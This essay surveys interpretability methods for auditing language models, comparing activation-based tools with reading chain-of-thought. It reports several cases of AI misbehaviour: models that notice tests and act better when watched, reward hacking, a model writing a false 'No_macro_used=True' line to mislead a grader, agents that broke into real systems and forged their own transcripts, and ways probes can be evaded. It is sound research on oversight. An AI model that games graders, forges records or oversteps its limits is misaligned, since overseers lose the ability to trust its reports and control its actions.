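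In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) studied models that replace some written steps with "latent thoughts", which are activations fed back in as input. Earlier researchers had found that one such model, Coconut, seemed to consider several routes through a graph and then narrow them down. They took this as a sign of a search that the feedback made possible. Aswal and colleagues trained a control in the same way but without the feedback, and it showed the same pattern. Removing Coconut's latent thoughts lowered its accuracy on the graph problems only from 98.0% to 97.8%, but lowered its accuracy on arithmetic from 35.7% to 7.7%. The latent thoughts therefore matter for some tasks, but the pattern that looked like a search does not explain the model's success on graphs.

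An explanation should be tested on new kinds of cases as well as new examples, because it can fail on them in ways that are easy to miss. Munigety wrote down hypotheses about GPT-2 small before running the experiments, then repeated the tests with reworded prompts and unfamiliar names. The most important attention head restored almost as much of the right answer after rewording (0.96, versus 1.02 before). The SAE features still became active when expected, but their effect on the answer was much weaker, which a test of when they were active would have missed.

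Agreement between methods is evidence for an explanation only if the methods are unlikely to make the same error. The agreement between an NLA and an attribution graph about Claude Opus 4.6's sum was informative because they work in very different ways. By contrast, a probe and an activation oracle that both output a perimeter of 30 could each have computed it from the legs of the triangle.

### Networks with a known answer

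The most direct check uses a network for which the correct explanation is already known, such as a model organism. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a model to contain a known circuit for choosing between two names. They scored each method by how often it ranked a random connection inside the circuit above a random one outside it. The best method scored 0.81, and random ranking scored 0.44. Patching every connection separately, which measures each effect exactly, scored only 0.28. They suggest that this method had too few examples because it is slow, and that testing connections one at a time misses their joint effects. A circuit built on purpose may be easier or harder to find than one that arises in ordinary training.

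MIB's four tasks are arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, school science questions, and choosing between names. The benchmark also has a private test set, in which the names task uses names and objects that are not in the public data. One of its measures for circuits is the average distance of the faithfulness score from 1 across many circuit sizes, so 0 is best. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B.

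| Method | Names | Arithmetic | Colours | Easy science | Hard science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching, which estimates patching effects from gradients | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching with gradients averaged over several steps | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Information flow routes, which use similarity between activations | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

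Averaging gradients over several steps gave the best overall results across all models. The similarity-based method did worse than a random circuit in two of the five columns, which is a good reason to include random circuits in the comparison. A score near 0 means that the circuit behaves like the model under this kind of ablation, but other circuits may do so equally well.

MIB's other track tests whether methods can find a given variable, such as the position of the correct option. Distributed alignment search did best, and SAE features were no better than ordinary neurons. In two-digit addition, the variable was whether to carry a 1, and distributed alignment search reached only 65% interchange accuracy at its best layer in Llama 3.1 8B. A low score like this could mean that the method missed the variable or that the model adds without carrying, as the attribution graphs suggested Claude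 3.5 Haiku does, and the score alone cannot show which.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports further gains from a competition built on MIB. Combining several circuit-finding methods helped, as did filtering out components with unstable effects. Non-linear methods were substantially better than earlier methods at finding variables. Given the results of Sutter and colleagues, such gains need to be checked on random networks, because a more flexible map can raise the score without revealing more about the model.

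### One standard for both kinds of explanation

Most of these checks have a counterpart for CoT, and earlier experiments have already used several of them.

| Check | Explanation from activations | CoT |
|---|---|---|
| Could the method produce this anyway? | Apply it to a random or matched control network | Swap in another model's explanation of the same answer; look for reported hints where none exist |
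| Does the stated cause matter? | Patch or remove it, and compare with a random change of equal size | Change the stated fact in the prompt, or resample the step |
| Does it predict new cases? | Test on new names, wordings and tasks | Predict answers to changed questions, with and without the CoT |
| Does another explanation fit as well? | Search for other circuits or algorithms, and report all that pass | Test rival accounts, including causes the CoT leaves out |
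| Does it recover a known cause? | Use a model with a known circuit or trait | Use a planted hint or a model with a known trait |
| How stable is it? | Repeat with other data and random starting points | Sample several CoTs |

The random-network control cannot be applied directly to CoT, because a language model with random weights writes gibberish that nobody would mistake for an explanation. Mayne and colleagues used a better control by comparing models' own explanations with fluent ones from another model, and the models' own explanations did better. CoT does worse on tests of whether it recovers known causes, since it often leaves out hints that changed the answer.

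Suppose an attribution graph suggests that the model copied 32 from the false line in the triangle prompt, while the CoT presents 32 as the sum of the sides. Changing the false total tests both explanations. If the answer changes to match the new total each time, the prediction from the graph was correct and the CoT is wrong about where the number came from.

This does not rule out a model that calculates 30 and then discards it. To test this, researchers could suppress the copied figure just before the output. A model that has already calculated 30 may still give it, while one that only copies has too few layers left to calculate it. Before trusting the result, researchers would need to repeat the test on prompts with other triangles and compare the suppression with a random change of the same size.

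## Do internal methods find what the written reasoning misses?

An internal explanation can pass all these checks and still add nothing to what an auditor could have learned from the transcript. Whether it adds anything depends on what researchers compare it with. A capable language model that reads the whole transcript is much harder to beat than a program that searches the CoT for the word "test".

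### When activations can add to a transcript

A model computes its activations from the text it has read and written so far. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, works out what this means for anyone who monitors a model through its activations. If the transcript settles a fact, such as which city a user asked about, information about that fact can only be lost on the way to the activation, and again when an NLA puts the activation into words:

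information in the description ≤ information in the activation ≤ information in the transcript

Activations can add to what an ideal reader learns from the transcript only when the transcript leaves a question open. For example, the transcript may not show whether a hint caused an answer, because a model that used the hint and a model that ignored it could produce the same transcript.

Real readers can fall short of this ideal because they overlook things. Bazzani and Mossing's results suggest that a stronger model may find in the text what a weaker one gets only from NLA descriptions. So when a white-box method beats a weak text monitor, the monitor may simply have missed something that was in the text.

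Denamganaï also measured how much a monitor can recover in practice, using 96 real conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B. Each conversation came with a short account that the transcript made true, and false rivals that changed one or two of its claims. The monitor had to rank the true account above the rivals. Wording alone can give the true account away, so the baseline is the monitor's score when the evidence is shuffled between conversations:

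gain = (score − score with shuffled evidence) ÷ (perfect score − score with shuffled evidence)

If a monitor scores 60% with shuffled evidence and 68% with the right evidence, its gain is 20%. The table shows the gains when the monitor was a language model.

| What the monitor reads | Gain |
|---|---|
| The transcript | 92–100% |
| The NLA's description | 12% for Qwen, about 25% for Gemma |
| An activation oracle's answer to a general request | 19% |
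| The top words from the logit lens | At most 7% |

The descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation an account came from, with gains of 58–74% for Qwen. They keep the topic but lose the details that separate a true account from a similar false one.

The transcript was bound to do well in that test, because it settled every fact. A second test examined whether a hint had caused a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which a transcript can leave open. The two models answered without a CoT, and a run without the hint established whether it had caused each answer. A linear probe could find this in the activations because it had been trained on labelled examples of exactly this property. The NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and monitors that read them recovered little, as did monitors that read the output of the oracle or the lens. The activations therefore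 held useful information that the methods for turning them into text mostly failed to express.

Denamganaï also proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will understand an NLA correctly. Suppose the verbalizer swapped the words "rewarded" and "penalised" in every description and the reconstructor swapped them back. The score would stay the same, but a human reader would get every such claim backwards. Such private codes do not seem to explain the poor results for Qwen. A reconstructor from a different NLA family, which had never trained with Qwen's verbalizer, did as well with its descriptions as Qwen's own reconstructor. Gemma's own reconstructor, however, did have an advantage when the descriptions kept their original wording.

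### Unstated suspicion of a test

A transcript may also not show whether the model suspected a test. Auditors need to know this because a model may behave better when it thinks someone is checking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6. They took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. A language model graded the descriptions, and a transcript counted as aware if any description referred to a test. A separate grader checked whether Opus had written anything about being tested.

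In one run of the blackmail scenario, Opus decided against blackmail, and its reasoning never mentioned a test. An NLA description from the same run contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

The researchers applied both measures to seven alignment evaluations and nine tests of ability. On 10 of the 16, the NLA marked more than 5% of transcripts as showing awareness of being tested, and on 7 of those 10, Opus never wrote that it might be in a test. For comparison, they used 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff working with the model on code. The NLA marked two of them (4%), both conversations about designing evaluations.

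The 4% figure for real use comes from only 50 transcripts, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%, and a reading slightly above 5% is not clearly different from it. A transcript also counts as aware if just one of its 50 descriptions is flagged, so a grader that wrongly flagged one description in 1,000 would mark about 5% of transcripts. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them, which is good agreement but doesn't rule out errors as rare as one in 1,000.

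It is also unclear whether a model that recognises a test problem suspects that it is being tested. On SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, one description that counted as showing such awareness read "Consistent with swebench task format". A model may recognise where a problem comes from without drawing any conclusion about its own situation, just as a student can recognise an old exam question in a textbook without thinking that an exam is under way.

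The text baseline was narrow too, since it counted only what Opus wrote unprompted. An auditor could also ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this might work but give two reasons for preferring the NLA. A model that rereads the whole transcript may put together clues it had not connected at the time, and a deceptive model may lie. Both reasons are sensible, but neither shows that the NLA would detect more than asking the model would.

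On the blackmail evaluation, reading the text revealed suspicion of a test in more transcripts than the NLA did. This was the only evaluation where Opus wrote about being tested in more than 5% of transcripts. Sampling is part of the reason the NLA found fewer. If a model states its suspicion in 20 tokens of a 3,000-token response, 50 random tokens will include at least one of those 20 only about 28% of the time. But the NLA's descriptions of tokens right next to such statements did not mention a test, so more sampling might not have solved the problem.

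### Changing a belief that nobody can observe

Researchers cannot observe what Opus believed, so they cannot check the NLA's readings against the truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead tested whether the readings changed when the belief should change. They did this by comparing evaluations with real use, steering the model, and rewriting the prompts.

To steer the model, the researchers took the difference between its activations on a prompt that said the model was being tested and on a matched prompt that did not. They then added or subtracted this difference at every layer. On all six evaluations they tried, adding it raised the NLA's readings and subtracting it lowered them, even on general knowledge and science questions where the model never wrote about a test. This shows that the NLA can detect that direction in the activations. It is weaker evidence that the NLA detects suspicion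 in ordinary runs, because the researchers introduced the signal themselves.

Claude rewrote the questions in eleven evaluations to sound more like real use. One was a formal chemistry exam problem about an unknown compound. In the new version, a user says "Hey, I ran an NMR on a compound I just synthesized" and asks for help identifying it. The NLA's readings fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several differences were small enough to be noise. This check doesn't edit the activations, so it avoids the problem with steering. However, the rewriting also removes the exam format, so the readings would fall even if they had only reflected the format.

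Together, the checks support using the NLA to compare evaluations with one another. As the researchers point out, they do not justify treating its readings as probabilities. A reading of 20% does not mean the model believed it was in a test 20% of the time.

### What a model does without the suspicion

Auditors did not need an internal method to find suspicion of testing in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Henry (2026) reports in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the model showed no misbehaviour in 100 scenarios designed to elicit it, and that its text expressed suspicion of a test in over 80% of them. The text could not show how the model would have behaved without that suspicion.

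Anthropic's researchers steered the model away from suspecting that it was being tested. Some of the steering directions came from the difference between telling the model that a scenario was fictional and telling it that the scenario was real. The model then mentioned tests less often. It misbehaved in 0 to 5% of scenarios in most settings, but in up to 8 or 9% with some directions. Random directions neither reduced mentions of tests nor increased misbehaviour.

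*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in December 2025, takes this to mean that the original tests measured evaluation awareness, not alignment. Anthropic's researchers were more cautious. Henry reports that they thought recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, and that even the worst steered version misbehaved no more often than the previous model, which did so about 11% of the time. On either reading, the intervention produced a result that the CoT could not have. A black-box alternative is to write scenarios so realistic that the model suspects nothing, but Google DeepMind considers this very hard, at least in the long run.

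### Finding a hidden goal

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also audited a model organism, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Marks and colleagues had created. Its training texts included invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. These included a preference for chocolate in recipes and one against advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

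The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the model and, depending on the condition, use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. To succeed, it had to find the root cause of the model's odd behaviours, not just notice one of them, such as the chocolate. The root cause was that the model had learned that these behaviours exploited errors in reward models.

| Training data the agent could search | Without an NLA | With an NLA |
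|---|---|---|
| None | Earlier tools did not reliably succeed | Agents found the root cause |
| All of it | Agents did worse than with the original training texts alone | Agents succeeded more often |
| Only the original training texts, which included the invented documents | Agents did well by searching | No benefit |

In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed chocolate in the reply and applied the NLA to that reply. The NLA sometimes described the behaviour as an instance of known reward-model biases. The SAE did not reliably help in any condition. It had features for individual habits, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. In earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, an SAE had helped only when its own training data included the invented documents.

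Simple text search can be a strong method. An agent that could search the original training texts often typed "reward model" and found the fictional study almost immediately. Agents with access to all the training data did worse because they expected the fault to lie in the later stages of training and spent most of their time searching there.

The NLA had some advantages that a real audit might lack. The researchers trained it at a layer where earlier work had located the relevant concept, and an NLA trained at a later layer mentioned individual habits but not reward models. They also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, after finding that the previous grader undervalued it. The change is reasonable, but it favours tools that produce such evidence.

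The verbalizer also started as a copy of the model organism, so it may have learned about the fictional study from the same training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that training the NLA drew out knowledge the model organism already had. Whether the verbalizer read the goal from the activation or remembered it hardly matters to an auditor looking for a hidden goal, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what that activation did. The NLA mainly helped the agents connect odd habits to a common cause, and made little difference to how many habits they found.

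### When ordinary questions work as well

White-box methods have done less well in audits of other model organisms. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies that suited a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers tested which techniques helped an auditing model guess the secret. In most settings, the best was a prefill attack, in which the auditor writes the first few words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. This is a black-box technique, though it needs an interface that accepts a partly written reply. The logit lens and SAEs also helped in some settings.

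*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri and colleagues, covers a wider range of hidden traits. It consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation, that the model does not disclose when asked. An auditing agent did best with black-box tools that used other language models to write varied prompts for the target. White-box tools sometimes helped, but some tools that performed well on their own did not make the agent more successful.

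Models that learned their behaviour from invented documents were easier to audit than those trained on example conversations. The model organism in the NLA trial learned about reward-model biases from invented documents, so it may have been easier to audit than a model that acquired a goal another way.

### Probes for cheating

Secret goals are rare in practice, but cheating on tasks is common. When auditing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a case where the model had been told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. The model used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLA descriptions presented this line as a trick to mislead a grader, although the model wrote nothing of the kind. Anyone who read the script closely could have caught the false statement, but the NLA added a probable motive, which is much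 harder to check.

People cannot read every transcript, and having a second language model read them all is slow and expensive. A linear probe costs far less. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) applies probes to reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task without doing what it was meant to require. The study found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs by three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common tests of AI agents. It defines reward hacking broadly, including reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution when told to solve the problem independently.

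The researchers built the detector from a difference of average activations on simple invented code examples. To see what the resulting direction represents, they looked for internet texts that activated it strongly. One describes manufacturers who design computers to be fast only in speed tests. Another describes a program that hid information in images to cheat at its task. Goodfire reports that its probes catch cases that language models monitoring the CoT miss, and that the probes generalise well beyond their training data.

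These internet texts support the label, but their writers were describing cheating rather than doing it. The same direction could also become active when a model discusses or repairs a flaw in a test, so the probe may detect the topic of cheating as well as the act. The word "hiding" in the J-lens was misleading in a similar way.

A monitor's false alarm rate therefore matters as much as its detection rate. A monitor that flagged every run would catch everything a CoT monitor misses, and if half of all runs involved reward hacking, half of its alarms would be correct. In real use, cheating is likely to be rarer, so a larger share of alarms would be false. Suppose 1% of runs involve cheating, and a probe detects 90% of them but also flags 5% of honest runs. In 10,000 runs, it would raise 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of its alarms would be correct. The probe could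 still help choose which transcripts a slower, more careful monitor should read.

Models might also learn to avoid a probe. Henry cites work by Bailey and colleagues, who reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, though they needed access to the probe or control over training. Developers control training, so they could cause this by accident, just as they have accidentally trained against a CoT monitor. Goodfire suggests using its probes to pause runs and to find broken tasks that encourage cheating. Both uses are safer than including the probe's output in the reward, because neither directly rewards the model for escaping detection.

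### What investigators had to work with

In the summer of 2026, agents built on OpenAI models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand why, and reported their work in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Henry's summary, their evidence was about 1,300 transcripts, which contained the agents' written reasoning, and the message board the agents had used to coordinate.

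The agents had tried to tamper with some of this evidence. They believed a grader would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to edit or delete them. METR found successful forgeries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. All were minor, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better ones. Reading the activations would have been valuable here, because editing a transcript does not change what the model computed when it acted. But according to Henry, the words "activation" and "interpretability" do not appear in the report. The investigators could not question the main model, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not query it either.

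A transcript takes little space to store, but storing every activation from a long run by hundreds of agents is not feasible. An internal method can therefore help investigate an incident only if it was running at the time, or if the developer has kept the model and can run the transcript through it again. In the second case, a forged transcript would not reproduce the original activations.

OpenAI wrote that the chain-of-thought monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This monitoring was not running at the time, so the incident is not evidence that reading the written reasoning fails.

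Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained access to real systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. Anthropic missed the fourth because it had overlooked a set of transcripts, and it corrected this by searching more text. The wider search covered about 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

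Explaining the incidents was harder than finding them. In one case, the model treated real systems as part of a simulation in its reasoning, and Anthropic wanted to know whether the model believed this or was making an excuse. Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* describes two tests. In the first, researchers showed fresh copies of the model pieces of evidence from the incident, one at a time. The copies correctly recognised 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had recognised only 1% of them in its reasoning.

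The gap could mean that the model failed to notice the evidence while focused on its task, or that it noticed but did not write it down. The first test compares one text with another, so it cannot distinguish these possibilities. A probe trained to tell real systems from simulated ones could, if it worked reliably on the activations from the incident.

In the second test, the researchers rewrote parts of the transcript so that it plainly described real systems. The model then rated its actions as slightly more likely to do real harm, but it continued. This test gives better evidence about what drove the behaviour because it changes the supposed cause. If the model had continued mainly because it believed it was in a simulation, removing the grounds for that belief should have made more difference. Both tests require only the model's text.

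Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the limits of a UK AI Security Institute test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has put significant work into such investigations, because they often depend on knowing what a model was thinking when it acted or which parts of its situation drove its decision.

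### Two teams turn to practical problems

These demands have changed what the leading interpretability teams work on. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured its progress by how accurately the SAEs rebuilt activations from a small number of features. The team later concluded that it had learned little from this measure, because nobody knew how much a smaller error mattered. It learned more from concrete tasks, such as the comparison in which ordinary probes beat probes on SAE features.

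The team now ties each project to a task with a measurable result, such as finding the hidden goal of a model organism or predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. It advises researchers to begin with the simplest methods, including prompting, steering, probes and reading the CoT, and to develop more complicated ones only when these fail. Its main example is steering Sonnet 4.5, where the best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts and SAEs, despite years of research, did no better.

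A measurable task can mislead too. The team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model openly tells itself to lie. It would do very well on a test made up of such cases but fail against a model that deceives without saying so. The team still considers reverse-engineering whole networks one reasonable bet among several, but wants to judge this work by what it achieves on practical tasks.

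A year later, Anthropic changed its priorities to put more weight on internal methods. Lindsey is concerned that text-based monitoring will become less reliable, and wants white-box monitors that can catch misconduct during training and use. This is compatible with Google DeepMind's position, since the simple methods it recommends trying first already include probes and steering.
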